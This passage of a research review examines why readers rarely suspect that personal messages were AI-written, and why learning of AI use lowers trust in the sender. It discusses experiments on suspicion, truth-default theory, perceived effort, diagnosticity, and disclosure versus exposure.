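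Even then, a gap between belief and rating could come from leniency or from neglecting the probability. To distinguish the two, researchers could tell readers that, say, 30% of the senders in the study had used a chatbot, and keep that number on the screen while readers rated Alex. The formula predicts a rating of about −0.01. If readers gave ratings close to that with the number in view but much higher ones without it, neglect would be the better explanation. If their ratings stayed well above −0.01 even with the number in view, leniency would be more plausible.

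In their first survey, Zhu and Molnar asked how many people use AI for messages but not whether Alex had. Dolan describes questions in the second experiment about how much time and mental effort went into the message and how accurately it reflected the sender's feelings. The questions about time and effort come closer to measuring suspicion, because a lenient reader who suspects the sender used a chatbot should still guess that the message took less time. But a reader might also give a low estimate because they think the sender writes quickly.

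Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024) asked readers directly whether they thought a text was AI-generated. In the three experiments in *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, a total of 940 Americans reviewed fictional freelancers, each with a sample press release. The instructions said that the freelancers might have used AI, so these readers were in much the same position as Zhu and Molnar's highlighting group. They rated each press release on a five-point scale from definitely human-written to definitely AI-generated, and then said how likely they would be to hire the freelancer.

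Depending on the freelancer's apparent gender, race or nationality, readers thought that 35% to 42% of the press releases were probably or definitely AI-generated. If "probably" means a chance above one half, readers must have given AI an average chance of at least 18% to 21%, even if everyone else was certain that a person had written the text. Many surely weren't certain, so the true average was likely well above the 19% implied for Alex. This doesn't show that Alex's readers were equally suspicious, because Kadoma and colleagues had deliberately made half of the press releases, all written by people, sound more like AI, for instance by changing "friendly villagers" to "affable villagers". Asking about AI just before asking about hiring also makes the thought hard to put aside.

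Readers' stated likelihood of hiring the freelancer fell from around 75 out of 100 at the lowest level of suspicion about AI use to around 40 at the highest. But suspicion may not have caused the whole drop, since a reader who disliked a press release had a reason both to suspect AI and to hire someone else.

In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) had 214 participants rate four unlabeled posts for trustworthiness before any mention of AI, so that the mention could not affect the ratings. Participants then saw the posts again and said whether they thought a person had written each one without AI. An AI model had processed three of the four. Participants were right 49% of the time, about the same as guessing, and when unsure they tended to assume a human author.

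This supports low suspicion over leniency, because the question was about who wrote the post, and participants could answer "AI" without calling the author lazy or insincere. It is weaker evidence about Alex's email, which a chatbot had written from scratch, because Joos and colleagues had AI refine posts that people had already written. Their participants also first heard about AI after giving the trust ratings, so the answers show what they believed once asked. They may not have thought about AI while rating the posts.

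## Why the possibility of AI use does not come to mind

In Zhu and Molnar's first experiment, 72% of the participants had used a chatbot for some purpose in the previous two weeks. Yet those who were told nothing about AI beforehand rated Alex about as one would expect if chatbots didn't exist. The simplest explanation is that they never thought Alex might have used one. They may instead have presumed, as people usually do, that the message was what it appeared to be. Some may not have known how well a chatbot can write, and others may have preferred not to think that a friend had used one.

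### Judging from what is visible

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman used the phrase "what you see is all there is" to describe people's habit of judging from the information in front of them without asking what is missing. A reader of Alex's email sees warm words with Alex's name underneath, and nothing on the screen suggests that a chatbot wrote them.

Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, tested this habit with a guessing game that paid for accuracy. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants estimated their average. Participants first saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed, and added numbers from the other side only if there were fewer than three to show. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about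 it correctly before starting.

Suppose someone sees 130, guesses "above", and then sees 110, 130 and 150. The four visible numbers average 130. But two numbers are missing, and both must be below 100, because otherwise the computer would have shown them. Numbers below 100 average 70 in this game, so the best estimate is (130 + 110 + 130 + 150 + 70 + 70) ÷ 6, or 110.

Many participants answered as if the missing numbers didn't exist. Enke scored each answer from 0 for the correct estimate (110 in this example) to 1 for a plain average of the visible numbers (130). Only about half the participants were consistent enough to classify with confidence, but 87% of those scored exactly 0 or 1. These participants seem either to have thought of the missing numbers and handled them correctly, or to have ignored them completely.

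They might also have remembered the missing numbers but not known how to correct for them. To check, Enke gave some participants a one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers the computer hadn't shown. The hint didn't explain how to make the correction, but the median score fell from 0.50 to 0.10, or from 120 to 112 in the example. The mean fell less, from 0.50 to 0.30, so the reminder wasn't enough for some people.

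In the highlighting condition, as with Enke's hint, people already had most of the relevant knowledge, and a reminder changed their answers. Enke also found that people neglected the missing numbers more when the rest of the arithmetic was harder, even though the missing numbers were no harder to work out. That experiment was on arithmetic, so we can only guess that the same is true of correspondence. If it is, someone hurrying through a full inbox will be less likely to think of AI than a survey participant reading a single email.

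*Seen and not seen*, the pandemic experiment, is a closer parallel because its participants judged people. In May 2021, they judged strangers who ate indoors at a restaurant or went to a crowded bar as if those strangers were vaccinated. They were more critical when prompted to think about vaccination.

Ignorance is a poor explanation for this result. Anybody in the United States in May 2021 knew that there was a vaccine and that many people hadn't had it, and whether others were vaccinated mattered for their own health. If people can overlook vaccination during a pandemic, it is not very surprising that they overlook the possibility of AI use when reading a thank-you note.

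Still, the ratings don't show what participants were thinking. Someone who assumed that people in crowded bars were vaccinated would have given the same ratings as someone who never thought about vaccines. The same goes for readers who assumed that Alex wrote the email.

### Presuming honesty

Levine, who studies deception, built *truth-default theory* around assumptions of this kind. The theory holds that people presume others are honest and don't consider that they might not be until something triggers the thought. Levine considers this mostly a good thing, since communication could hardly work without it and most people are honest most of the time, but it also makes people easy to deceive.

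Levine's triggers include:

- a known motive to lie
- a manner or behavior that seems deceptive
- a statement that the listener already knows to be false
- a warning from a third party

Readers in Zhu and Molnar's no-information condition had little to make them suspicious. They received no warning, couldn't see Alex's face and had no facts that contradicted the email. The two job applicants did have a motive to make themselves look good, but that is a weaker reason for doubt than a motive to lie. The highlighting group, by contrast, received something close to a third-party warning.

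Levine's *When to believe lies*, an essay for the philosophy website IAI, uses the reader as an example of the theory. Few readers will have wondered whether Levine really wrote *Duped*, a book on deception published under Levine's name, until the essay raises the question. They can then consider the possibility that Levine didn't, but most still won't take it seriously.

Alex's readers behaved similarly. Their ratings fell when the survey raised the possibility of AI use, but only by about a fifth of the full penalty. Limited attention explains why a reminder had any effect, but not why the effect was so small. A presumption of honesty that the reminder only partly weakens would explain both, but so would a sensible belief that most messages don't involve AI. The small drop is therefore only weak support for Levine's theory.

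The theory also doesn't fit the case perfectly, because having a chatbot write a thank-you note isn't the same as lying. Alex's email makes no claim about who chose the words, and the gratitude in it could be real. To cover the case, the presumption that what a person says is true has to be extended to a presumption that the person wrote it. The extension is fairly natural, since both involve taking a message at face value. *Automated Trust* (Levine, 2026) applies the theory to AI, misinformation and fact-checking, but it begins with students who used references that AI had made up. Those references were false, which a generated thank-you note needn't be.

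Levine's defense of the default also depends on how common honesty is. Presuming that the sender wrote the message is a good rule as long as most senders write their own. If chatbots came to write most long emails, the rule would be a bad one, but people might keep following it for years out of habit. Employers on Freelancer.com did change their behavior after chatbots spread, but they had money at stake.

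### Knowing what chatbots can do

Someone who thinks that chatbots produce only stiff, generic prose might take a warm, detailed email as proof that a human wrote it. If this misconception explained the lack of suspicion, people who knew more about AI should have rated Alex lower. Zhu and Molnar asked participants five questions about their knowledge of AI, including how familiar they were with AI tools and how confident they were in writing effective prompts. The answers did not correlate significantly with the ratings of Alex.

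This evidence is weaker than it looks because participants rated their own expertise, and a correlation across all four groups could hide effects that cancel out. For example, experts might be warier than other people when they are told nothing about AI, but more forgiving when they are told that Alex used it.

Molnar told Dolan that participants who frequently sent AI-written or AI-edited messages were no more likely than others to suspect that somebody else had. This surprised the researchers, who had expected experience to make people more skeptical. People who use AI this way know that it can write a personal message, but apparently they can still read someone else's without considering the possibility.

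Heavy users might still suspect AI more often but mind it less, and so give Alex the same rating as everyone else. The question about effort in the second experiment is a better check on this than the ratings are. Zhu and Molnar could also have missed a small difference in either experiment. With about 160 readers in the no-information group, they would probably have missed a correlation much weaker than 0.2.

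Knowing that chatbots can write a convincing apology is also different from having been fooled by one. Zhu and Molnar point to research showing that people respond differently to risks they have read about and risks they have experienced. They cite a 2018 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which participants became better at judging how far to trust a phishing detector only after using it and getting feedback, not after just reading a description of it.

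In ordinary correspondence, people rarely find out whether AI wrote a message they received. Someone who believes a generated apology could receive a hundred more and learn nothing from them. This may be why familiarity with AI does so little to make people suspicious, because using a chatbot shows them what it can do but not how often others have used it to write to them.

### Thinking well of friends

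On average, Zhu and Molnar's participants guessed that 42.4% of Americans had at some time used a chatbot to write or edit a message. They guessed only 34.0% for their own friends, relatives and close colleagues. Zhu and Molnar suggest that wishful thinking may be involved, because it is unpleasant to imagine that a friend's kind words came from a machine.

People may also know something about their friends. Someone whose friends are mostly retired might reasonably guess a lower figure for them than for the country, and someone surrounded by programmers might guess a higher one. Participants' guesses varied more for their own circles (a standard deviation of 28.7 percentage points) than for the country (22.1), as one would expect if they were thinking about actual people. That doesn't rule out wishful thinking, but it makes the eight-point gap less surprising.

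Wishful thinking about friends is also a poor explanation for how readers treated Alex. It should have made them more generous to the friend and the colleague than to the two job applicants, but the implied probability of AI use was about 19% for both pairs. Readers who heard nothing about AI were also no warier of a stranger's dating profile, where they had no friendship to protect. A broader wish to think well of everybody could explain that result, but it would be hard to distinguish from Levine's presumption of honesty.

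### How common people think AI use is

Perhaps readers do think about AI but believe that hardly anyone uses it for messages. Zhu and Molnar argue that people consistently underestimate this use. Their participants guessed that 42.4% of Americans had ever used a chatbot for a message, but 45.7% of the participants had done so in the previous two weeks. They also guessed that 31.6% of Americans did so at least weekly, but 37.9% of the participants had done so on at least two of the previous 14 days.

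These comparisons compare a guess about the whole country with the habits of people who take surveys online. About 60% of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, well above the national share, and AI use varied considerably with education. Participants with professional or doctoral degrees had used AI for messages on an average of 2.96 of the 14 days, compared with 1.51 for those without a college degree.

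Zhu and Molnar also cite a nationally representative survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming, which found that 39% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI for any purpose in August 2024. In Zhu and Molnar's own sample, three months later, 72% had used a chatbot in the previous two weeks, and about 53% of those users had used one for messages roughly weekly. If the same proportion of the 39% used AI for messages that often, they made up about 21% of Americans in that age group, and the guess of 31.6% was too high rather than too low.

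That calculation is crude because the two surveys used different questions, AI use was growing, and the 39% leaves out people over 64. Both surveys are also more than two years old, so they are weak evidence of how many people use AI for personal messages today. But the calculation shows that the evidence for underestimation depends almost entirely on who took the survey. The evidence that participants underestimated their friends' use is somewhat stronger, because their friends probably resemble them in age and education. Participants guessed that 24.8% of the people close to them used AI for messages weekly, well below the 37.9% of participants who did.

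Other research seems to point the opposite way. Purcell, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations*, conclude that people overestimate how much others use AI to communicate. They showed representative samples in Britain and the United States examples of tools that alter a person's text, voice or appearance on video. The 477 British participants rated how likely they were to use each tool, and how likely others were, on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages were 2.80 for themselves and 3.73 for others. In the second study, each of the 765 American participants rated either themselves or others on a scale from 0 to 100, and the averages were 40.44 for themselves and 71.41 for others.

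In a representative sample, people's expectations for themselves should roughly match their expectations for others, so if everyone expects to abstain more than average, some of them are wrong. But they could be wrong about themselves, because they may not foresee that they will come to use a tool, or they may not want to admit that they would. Purcell and colleagues didn't measure actual use, so they can't show whether people misjudge others or themselves, and "overestimate" is their interpretation.

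The two sets of results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Purcell and colleagues asked how likely people were to use a range of tools, some of which change a person's face or voice. Zhu and Molnar asked what share of people had used chatbots for written messages. A likelihood of 71 out of 100 that "others" will use something doesn't mean that 71% of people will. Setionago (2026), in *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication*, adds that the data date from 2021 and 2022, before many current tools were in wide use, and that participants had to decide for themselves who "others" were. People thinking of strangers on the internet would probably answer differently from those thinking of their sister.

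Purcell and colleagues also conclude that people expect others to use these tools irresponsibly. Participants who rated a tool 10 points more acceptable rated their own likelihood of using it about 8 points higher, but others' likelihood only about 3 points higher. The weaker link may reflect a low opinion of other people, or equally that other people have their own standards, which a participant can only guess at.

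Alex's readers could believe that most people use AI tools and still not suspect a particular email, just as someone might not think of AI when a friend writes to say thank you.

### Open and secret use

Purcell and colleagues also found that secrecy bothers people much more when a survey draws attention to it. In the British study, every participant rated both open and secret use of each tool. Open use scored 3.41 for acceptability and secret use 2.72, a difference of about 17% of the scale. In the American study, each participant rated either open use or secret use. Open use scored 56.87 and secret use 53.62, a difference of about 3% of the scale, which was not statistically significant.

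Participants in the American study who saw the secret version had to notice for themselves that no one had disclosed the AI use. Most people evidently have some objection to secret use, but it doesn't seem to have come to mind when they had no open version to compare. Similarly, Alex's readers objected strongly to AI use when they heard about it, but otherwise gave no sign of considering it.

The comparison isn't perfect, because the two studies took place in different countries and the American one left out the milder tools. Asking about open and secret use together may also have made participants think they should rate the two differently. But the American participants knew they were judging AI tools. If people can overlook secrecy even then, they are unlikely to think of it when no one has mentioned AI.

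### Inattention or unspoken belief?

In an account for the University of Michigan, Molnar says that most people reading a personal message never consider that AI may have written it. This is an inference, because the experiments recorded what readers thought of Alex, not whether they considered AI.

The drop after highlighting supports the inference, because readers who had already considered AI and dismissed it would have had little reason to change their minds when told it was possible. However, the notice's description of chatbots may explain some of the drop.

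The behavior of heavy users is further evidence for inattention. In Zhu and Molnar's first experiment, people who used chatbots more also thought that more other people used them for messages, with correlations of at least 0.2, but they were no more suspicious of the message in front of them. This would be expected if they weren't considering how common AI messages were. However, a correlation of 0.2 is modest, so even if they were considering it, their slightly higher estimate would have lowered their ratings only slightly.

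Zhu and Molnar's data, which are online, would allow a better test. If readers ignore AI until reminded of it, their estimates of how many people use it should be related to their ratings of Alex in the highlighting group but not in the no-information group. A clear relationship in the no-information group would mean that those readers had been thinking about AI. Participants gave their estimates after rating Alex, so some may have adjusted the estimates to fit their ratings. A better study would collect the estimates a week earlier, among questions on other subjects.

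The first impressions that readers wrote in their own words could also help show whether they thought of AI. Zhu and Molnar scored these for positive and negative words, but one could also count how many people in the no-information group mentioned AI before the survey did. That count would be a minimum, since some readers might suspect a chatbot and be too polite to say so.

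## Why believing that AI was used lowers trust in the sender

Readers think much less of Alex when they learn that a chatbot wrote Alex's email, even though the wording is the same. They must have inferred something from the email that they no longer believe. One reader in Zhu and Molnar's first experiment objected that Alex hadn't even taken the time to say thank you personally after receiving so much help. The reader may have meant that Alex made no effort, or that the thanks weren't really Alex's.

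### Lost effort and lost self-expression

In their second experiment, Zhu and Molnar asked readers how much time and mental effort the sender had put into the message, and how accurately it reflected the sender's feelings. Readers who knew that AI had written it gave lower ratings on all three. According to Dolan, the lower ratings for mental effort and accuracy "completely explained" the AI penalty.

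Effort and accuracy often go together, but they don't have to. Somebody who signs a shop-bought condolence card put no effort into writing the verse but may have chosen one that is exactly right. A person can also spend an hour writing a warm but untrue letter to a boss they hate. Chatbot users also vary in effort and accuracy. Alex could have typed a page about what the friend's visits meant and asked for a tidier version, or typed six words and sent whatever came back.

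Readers also penalize AI use in messages that involve little self-expression. Zhu and Molnar cite an experiment by Lim and colleagues (2025) in which a fictitious company apologized for a data breach. People thought the apology less sincere and empathetic if ChatGPT had helped to generate it, and they were less willing to forgive the company. A press office usually writes such statements, and they don't express any particular person's feelings. Readers may have reacted to the lack of effort, or felt that the company wasn't taking the breach seriously.

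### What the mediation analysis can establish

Dolan's "completely explained" refers to a *mediation analysis*, which divides the effect of a cause into a part that runs through some intermediate step and a part that doesn't. Here are some made-up numbers. Suppose that learning about AI lowers readers' rating of Alex by 1 point, and lowers their estimate of Alex's effort by 2 points. Suppose also that, among readers who heard the same thing about AI, those who credit Alex with one more point of effort rate Alex 0.4 points higher. The part of the penalty that runs through effort is then 2 × 0.4, or 0.8, and the other 0.2 is the direct effect:

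total effect = (effect of AI news on perceived effort × link between perceived effort and rating) + direct effect

Zhu and Molnar found that believing AI was used lowered trust in the sender by two routes, one through mental effort and the other through accuracy. They couldn't distinguish the remaining direct effect from zero, which researchers call full mediation.

The evidence for the first half of each route is good. Zhu and Molnar randomly chose who would be told that AI had written the message, so being told must have caused the difference in perceived effort. But they didn't randomly choose who would believe that the sender had made an effort, so the 0.4 in the example is only a correlation and could have other causes.

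Readers who already dislike Alex may rate Alex's effort lower as a result. This is quite likely here, because in the first experiment ratings of ten different traits rose and fell almost together. Alternatively, an unmeasured factor may lower all the ratings at once. Molnar told Dolan that outsourcing a deeply personal message can feel like a betrayal and a sign of disrespect. A reader who felt insulted would probably give low ratings for effort, accuracy and character, and the damage done by the insult would then appear in the analysis as an effect of low perceived effort.

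The questions also overlap. Asking whether a message reflects the sender's true feelings is close to asking whether the sender is sincere or authentic, and both of those were among the ten traits in the first experiment. "Diligent" and "thoughtful" are similarly close to effort. If two questions measure nearly the same thing, either will seem to explain the other. For example, suppose we take people's temperature with both a glass thermometer and a digital one. Among people with the same digital reading, having flu will make hardly any difference to the glass reading. A mediation analysis would therefore find that the digital reading explains nearly all of the effect of flu on the glass reading, even though neither reading affects the other.

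So the result is compatible with the idea that readers punish lost effort and lost self-expression, but it doesn't rule out much else. A better test would vary the effort directly. Some readers could learn that Alex generated the email in ten seconds, and others that Alex spent forty minutes telling the chatbot what to say and rejecting drafts that didn't sound right. If the second Alex fared much better, effort or self-expression would be doing real work. (Separating those two would take another pair of groups, in which Alex spends the forty minutes on the layout.)

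Similarly, Khadpe and colleagues suggest testing whether recipients would respond more warmly to a messaging-app tool that showed how long the sender had struggled for words than to a plain AI label.

### Weaker evidence, or evidence against the sender?

If readers care about effort and self-expression, they could take AI help as a sign that the sender is cold, or they could just stop treating the message as a sign that the sender is warm. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) argues for the second, milder conclusion. It compares a colleague who thanks the cleaning staff every day unprompted with a manager who does so only after a reminder from HR. The manager may be nice, but thanks given after a reminder are weak evidence of that.

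Psychologists use the term *diagnosticity* for how much a behavior reveals about a person's character. If AI makes a message less diagnostic, an AI label should make a thank-you note improve its sender's reputation less and a nasty message damage it less. If readers simply disapprove of AI use, the label should hurt the sender's reputation in both cases. The two explanations make different predictions for unpleasant messages, but earlier studies had mostly used greetings, thanks and apologies.

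Khadpe and colleagues ran two studies with 399 people in all. Participants imagined planning a neighborhood fair with a friend called John. In the first study, people at a community meeting harshly criticized the plan, and John sent a short text either apologizing for the changes he had suggested or blaming the participant's suggestions. GPT-4 wrote both texts. Half of the participants also saw the label "parts of this message were written with the help of AI". The rest, who were in the no-information condition, saw no label.

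Participants then rated, from 1 to 9, how likely a warm person would be to communicate as John did, and how likely a cold person would be. The researchers turned the two answers into a score:

evidence of warmth = rating for a warm person ÷ (rating for a warm person + rating for a cold person)

Answers of 6 for a warm person and 2 for a cold one would give a score of 0.75. A score of 0.5 means that the message is not evidence of either warmth or coldness.

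Without a label, the apology scored 0.75 on average and the blaming message scored 0.39. With a label, both scored 0.50. Readers who saw the label seem to have drawn no conclusions about John from the message, good or bad. But the change for the blaming message was not statistically significant on its own, and each of the four groups had only about 30 people.

If we treat the scores as real probabilities, we can use Bayes' rule to calculate how each message would change a friend's confidence that John is a warm person. Suppose the friend starts out 70% sure, which is odds of 7 to 3. An apology with a score of 0.75 is three times as likely to come from a warm person as from a cold one, so the odds rise to 21 to 3, or about 88%. A blaming text with a score of 0.39 lowers the friend's confidence to about 60%. A message with a score of 0.50 leaves it at 70%. The label would therefore leave the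 friend's confidence about 18 percentage points lower after an apology, and about 10 points higher after an accusation, than it would be without the label.

The second study measured opinions of John directly. Participants rated his warmth from 1 to 7. The study also added two texts in which the plan for the fair had been well received. In one, John thanked the participant, and in the other he boasted about his own part.

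| John's message | Warmth without a label | Warmth with an AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Brag | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The label clearly made John seem less warm when he gave thanks or apologized. When he bragged or blamed, it made him seem slightly warmer, but neither increase was statistically significant. With about 35 people per group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 points lower to 0.8 higher for the brag, and from 0.4 lower to 0.7 higher for the blame. These ranges exclude a drop as large as the one for thanks, so a uniform dislike of AI users can't explain the results. They still allow a small drop, and they don't establish that a label makes an unpleasant sender seem nicer.

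The study also had no group that rated John before he sent anything, so his starting rating is unknown. If participants would have given him about 4.3 from the story alone, the labels pulled every rating toward that figure, as the diagnosticity account predicts. But the story describes John as a friend with whom the participant has a strong bond, so he might have started at 5. In that case, the labeled thank-you note left him worse off than sending nothing would have, and participants must have counted it against him. The score of exactly 0.50 for the labeled apology in the first study favors the first possibility. But the sample was small, and the true figure could be as low as about 0.42, which would make the labeled apology a slight sign of coldness.

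The warmth scale also measured more than trust. "Trustworthy" was only one of its eight items, and two others, "assertive" and "competitive", counted against warmth. Someone who needs a chatbot to write an angry text may well look less assertive, which would raise John's warmth score without making anyone trust him more.

Some related evidence comes from conversations rather than the single texts used in the laboratory. Khadpe and colleagues cite a study by Hohenstein and Jung (2020), who found that when people knew AI had been involved in a conversation that went badly, they held their partner less responsible for the outcome. Hohenstein and Jung compared AI to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the impact of a crash. Dunn reported greater doubt about positive AI-written messages, which also fits this pattern, though doubting a message isn't the same as thinking less of its sender.

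A plausible reason for the asymmetry is that people often have something to gain from sounding more grateful or sorrier than they are, while few have a reason to fake an accusation against a friend. A reader who learns that AI wrote the words therefore has more reason to doubt the feeling behind a thank-you note than behind a complaint.

### Competence is a different matter

Participants rated John as less competent when his message had an AI label. Averaged over all four messages, his competence score was 4.70 without the label and 4.09 with it, and the drop did not differ significantly between messages. An AI label on a complaint can therefore make the sender look less competent, even if it may do little harm to their reputation for kindness.

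These results suggest that effort and diagnosticity may both matter. John's competence rating, which included "hard working" among its five items, fell more or less regardless of the message. His warmth rating fell only when the message had made him look warm. If readers were punishing only a lack of effort, both ratings should have fallen for every message. Using AI may always suggest less effort or skill, which lowers opinions of competence. It may also make the message a poorer guide to the sender's feelings, which matters for warmth only if the message expressed kind feelings. Neither Khadpe and colleagues nor Zhu and Molnar tested this combined explanation.

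Spence's theory is compatible with two views of effort that seem to conflict. Zhu and Molnar treat effort as what makes a kind message credible, while Khadpe and colleagues suggest that people expect warm individuals to express warmth easily. Under Spence's theory, an apology can take effort and still come more easily to someone who is sorry.

### Lazy, or lost for words?

When the University of Michigan announced Zhu and Molnar's research, it explained the AI penalty as a tendency to blame the person for being lazy rather than the situation, such as a lack of time. In Khadpe and colleagues' second study, all 139 participants who had seen a label wrote down why they thought John had used AI. The researchers sorted the answers into five reasons, which were mentioned 145 times in total.

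| Reason for using AI | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Needed help finding the words | 73 |
| Sensitive topic | 30 |
| Lack of time | 22 |
| Laziness | 11 |
| Disregard for the recipient | 9 |

On this evidence, laziness is an uncommon explanation, and lack of time is twice as common. Half of the mentions concern difficulty finding the right words, which is hardly a criticism of the sender.

Whether people mostly blame John or his situation depends on how the 73 mentions of difficulty with words are classified. Khadpe and colleagues count them as judgments of John's competence. Together with mentions of laziness and disregard, they bring the total to 93 for John, against 52 for his situation. But anyone can struggle to find words after being humiliated at a community meeting. If that difficulty counts as part of the situation, the totals become 20 for John and 125 for his situation.

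The label and the question may both have led participants to judge John charitably. John had used AI for only part of a short text, while Alex had generated a whole email and changed nothing. Someone who has to explain why a friend did something will also tend to think of a reason, whereas Zhu and Molnar's readers wrote down their impression of Alex. The two sets of answers also measure different things. A participant can understand why John needed help and still learn less about him from the text, as the warmth ratings suggest.

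In *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins collected a third set of comments, from people who had read a work email or social media post and then learned whether AI was involved. About 13% of the points people made were that the author or the text seemed inauthentic or insincere, and only about 2% were that the author was lazy. Both figures include comments from people who learned that the author used no AI, so they understate how common either complaint is among readers who know AI was used. Insincerity still came up nearly seven times as often as laziness, which suggests that a loss of self-expression bothers readers more than a lack of effort, at least when they choose what to mention.

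Sahebi and colleagues worry that the loss of trust is especially unfair to people who write in a second language or use AI to overcome some other barrier. Using a chatbot is poor evidence that these people are lazy, and it may help them say more closely what they mean. But a reader who doesn't know about the barrier can't take it into account.

### The kind of message and the amount of help

Sahebi and colleagues measured the penalty for partial and complete AI use on the same text. All 547 participants in their main analysis read a message in favor of remote work from a man called JT, either as an email to colleagues or as a social media post. Afterward they learned that JT had written it alone, that he had used AI to "refine and present" his thoughts, or that AI had written it without his help or oversight. They then rated from 1 to 7 how dependable, honest, reliable, sincere and trustworthy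 JT seemed. These ratings are closer to a pure measure of trust in the sender than Zhu and Molnar's ten traits.

| Who wrote the text | Trust in JT, work email | Trust in JT, social media post |
|---|---|---|
| JT alone | 5.53 | 5.59 |
| JT with AI help | 5.38 | 4.80 |
| AI alone | 4.11 | 4.15 |

JT's rating fell by about 1.4 points in both settings when AI wrote the whole message. When AI only helped, it fell by 0.79 points on social media, more than half as much, but by only 0.15 in a work email, where the difference was not statistically significant. Sahebi and colleagues suggest that people expect personal expression on social media, while at work they see AI as a tool for getting things done and don't mind it if a person stays in charge.

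That is a reasonable interpretation, but the researchers made the email more formal and the post more casual so that each would seem natural. Readers may have found it odd that anyone would need help with a casual post, whatever site it appeared on. Both texts were also about remote work, and JT had no personal relationship with the reader.

John's messages also involved only partial AI use, so we can add them to the comparison. The penalty for partial help, in Cohen's d, was about 1.3 for John's apology, 0.9 for his thank-you text, 0.7 for JT's social media post and 0.2 for JT's work email. The penalty was larger for more personal messages. But the two teams measured different traits and described the AI help differently, so the order is more informative than the exact sizes.

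Research on advertising shows a similar difference. Sahebi and colleagues cite Kirk and Givi (2025), who found that people considered AI-written marketing messages inauthentic, and lost some loyalty to the company, when the messages were emotional but not when they were factual.

How the AI help is described probably matters too. JT used AI to refine and present his own thoughts, so readers knew that the opinions were his. John's label didn't show which parts AI had written, so even the idea of saying sorry, the crucial part of an apology, might have come from the chatbot. If this explains part of the difference, senders could lose less trust by specifying what the chatbot did.

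Some evidence supports that idea. The milder forms of help in Glikson and Asscher's experiment, translation and grammar correction, leave the sentiment of an apology entirely to the sender. Altay and Gilardi (2024), whose research Sahebi and colleagues also discuss, found that people rated news headlines with an AI label as less accurate because they assumed that AI had produced them without human oversight. That result is about trust in content, but a reader who sees a vague label on a personal message might also assume that the sender let AI write it without oversight.

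Some of the penalty may come from getting help of any kind. In an earlier study by Formosa and colleagues (2024), the more help a writer had received from AI, the less credit and responsibility people gave the writer for the text. The same happened when the help came from a person. Alex's friend would presumably also have been disappointed if a cousin had written the thank-you note. None of the experiments on Alex, John or JT included a human ghostwriter, so they can't show how much of the penalty is specific to AI.

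Human involvement doesn't always help, either. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* describes 16 experiments, with 27,000 participants, on how people judge creative writing. Participants consistently thought less of writing they believed AI had produced, and presenting it as a collaboration with AI didn't reliably reduce the penalty. They were judging the writing, though, not its sender. Perhaps people value a story partly as one person's creation, so any help from AI lessens its value, whereas they mostly want a work email to be clear and to represent the sender's views.

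But some messages at work are about feelings too. Sahebi and colleagues cite Coman and Cardon (2024), who studied professional writing and found that messages seemed less sincere and less caring when readers knew that a tool such as ChatGPT had helped. Congratulations and condolences from a manager need to sound caring, unlike an email about remote work, so a manager who automates them because JT's penalty was small (0.15) could be making a mistake.

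### Confession and exposure

Trust also depends on how the reader learns that AI was used. Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments on disclosed AI use with more than 5,000 participants. According to Sahebi and colleagues, disclosure in these experiments reduced trust in people in many roles, including analysts, professors and artists. Trust fell most when somebody else revealed the AI use, as Lee (2026) reports in *AI로 쓴 사과문, 받는 사람은 왜 진심을 덜 느낄까*, a Korean article about AI-written apologies.

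When someone else reveals that a sender used AI, the reader learns both that the sender used it and that the sender kept quiet about it. The silence may cause most of the extra loss of trust, because it bears directly on honesty. In research by Purcell and colleagues, British participants who rated both secret and open AI use likewise considered secret use less acceptable. Many senders probably never think to mention AI, so their silence isn't necessarily dishonest, but a reader who has just heard about it from a third party is unlikely to take that into account.

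Even a voluntary admission of using AI lowers trust. Schilke and Reimann argue that this happens because other people can't tell which parts of the job the person did or who is responsible for the result, and so they doubt whether the work is legitimate. The doubt is about the person, unlike a simple dislike of algorithms. This explanation also fits the small penalty for JT's work email, where readers knew fairly well what JT had contributed.

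Lee concludes that admitting AI use lowers trust in the sender and that getting caught lowers it more. Whether honesty is the better choice for the sender then depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose an admission lowers trust by 1 point and exposure lowers it by 1.5. Because readers rarely suspect AI unprompted, a sender who keeps quiet loses trust only if somebody finds out. Keeping quiet therefore loses less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below two in three, and for a single thank-you note it is surely far lower.

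The risk of exposure adds up for someone who regularly sends generated messages. If each message carries a 2% risk, a person who sends a friend 50 of them has about a 64% chance of getting caught at least once. The friend may then wonder whether the others were generated too. The experiments collect a single rating of a single message, so they can't measure this wider doubt and may underestimate how much exposure harms a long friendship.

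Most measurements of the AI penalty show how readers react to the bare fact that AI was used, without the sender admitting it or being caught. Zhu and Molnar told their readers about the AI use themselves, as did Sahebi and colleagues, so the disclosure didn't come from Alex or JT. The label on John's texts could have come from John or from his messaging app. The penalty could be smaller when senders openly admit using AI, if readers give them credit for honesty, and it is probably larger when senders are caught.

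### Wanting disclosure and penalizing it

After rating JT, participants in the experiment by Sahebi and colleagues said that, in general, it was important for people to disclose that AI had helped them write a text (an average of 5.40 on a scale from 1 to 7). They also predicted how such a disclosure would affect their own view of a text, from much more negative (1) to much more positive (7), and their average answer was 4.17, slightly above neutral. Yet those who had learned that AI wrote JT's message trusted him about 1.4 points less than those who had learned that he wrote it alone.

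People can consistently ask for disclosure and then react badly to it, although Sahebi and colleagues call this a disclosure paradox. Similarly, people may check the ingredients on a packet because they want to avoid some of them. About 8% of the points participants made about disclosure made a similar case for it, that it lets readers judge a text or verify its facts for themselves.

It is more puzzling that people apparently believe a disclosure won't bias them when it does. Sahebi and colleagues suggest that disclosure signals a lack of effort or expertise, which affects readers' judgments despite their stated beliefs.

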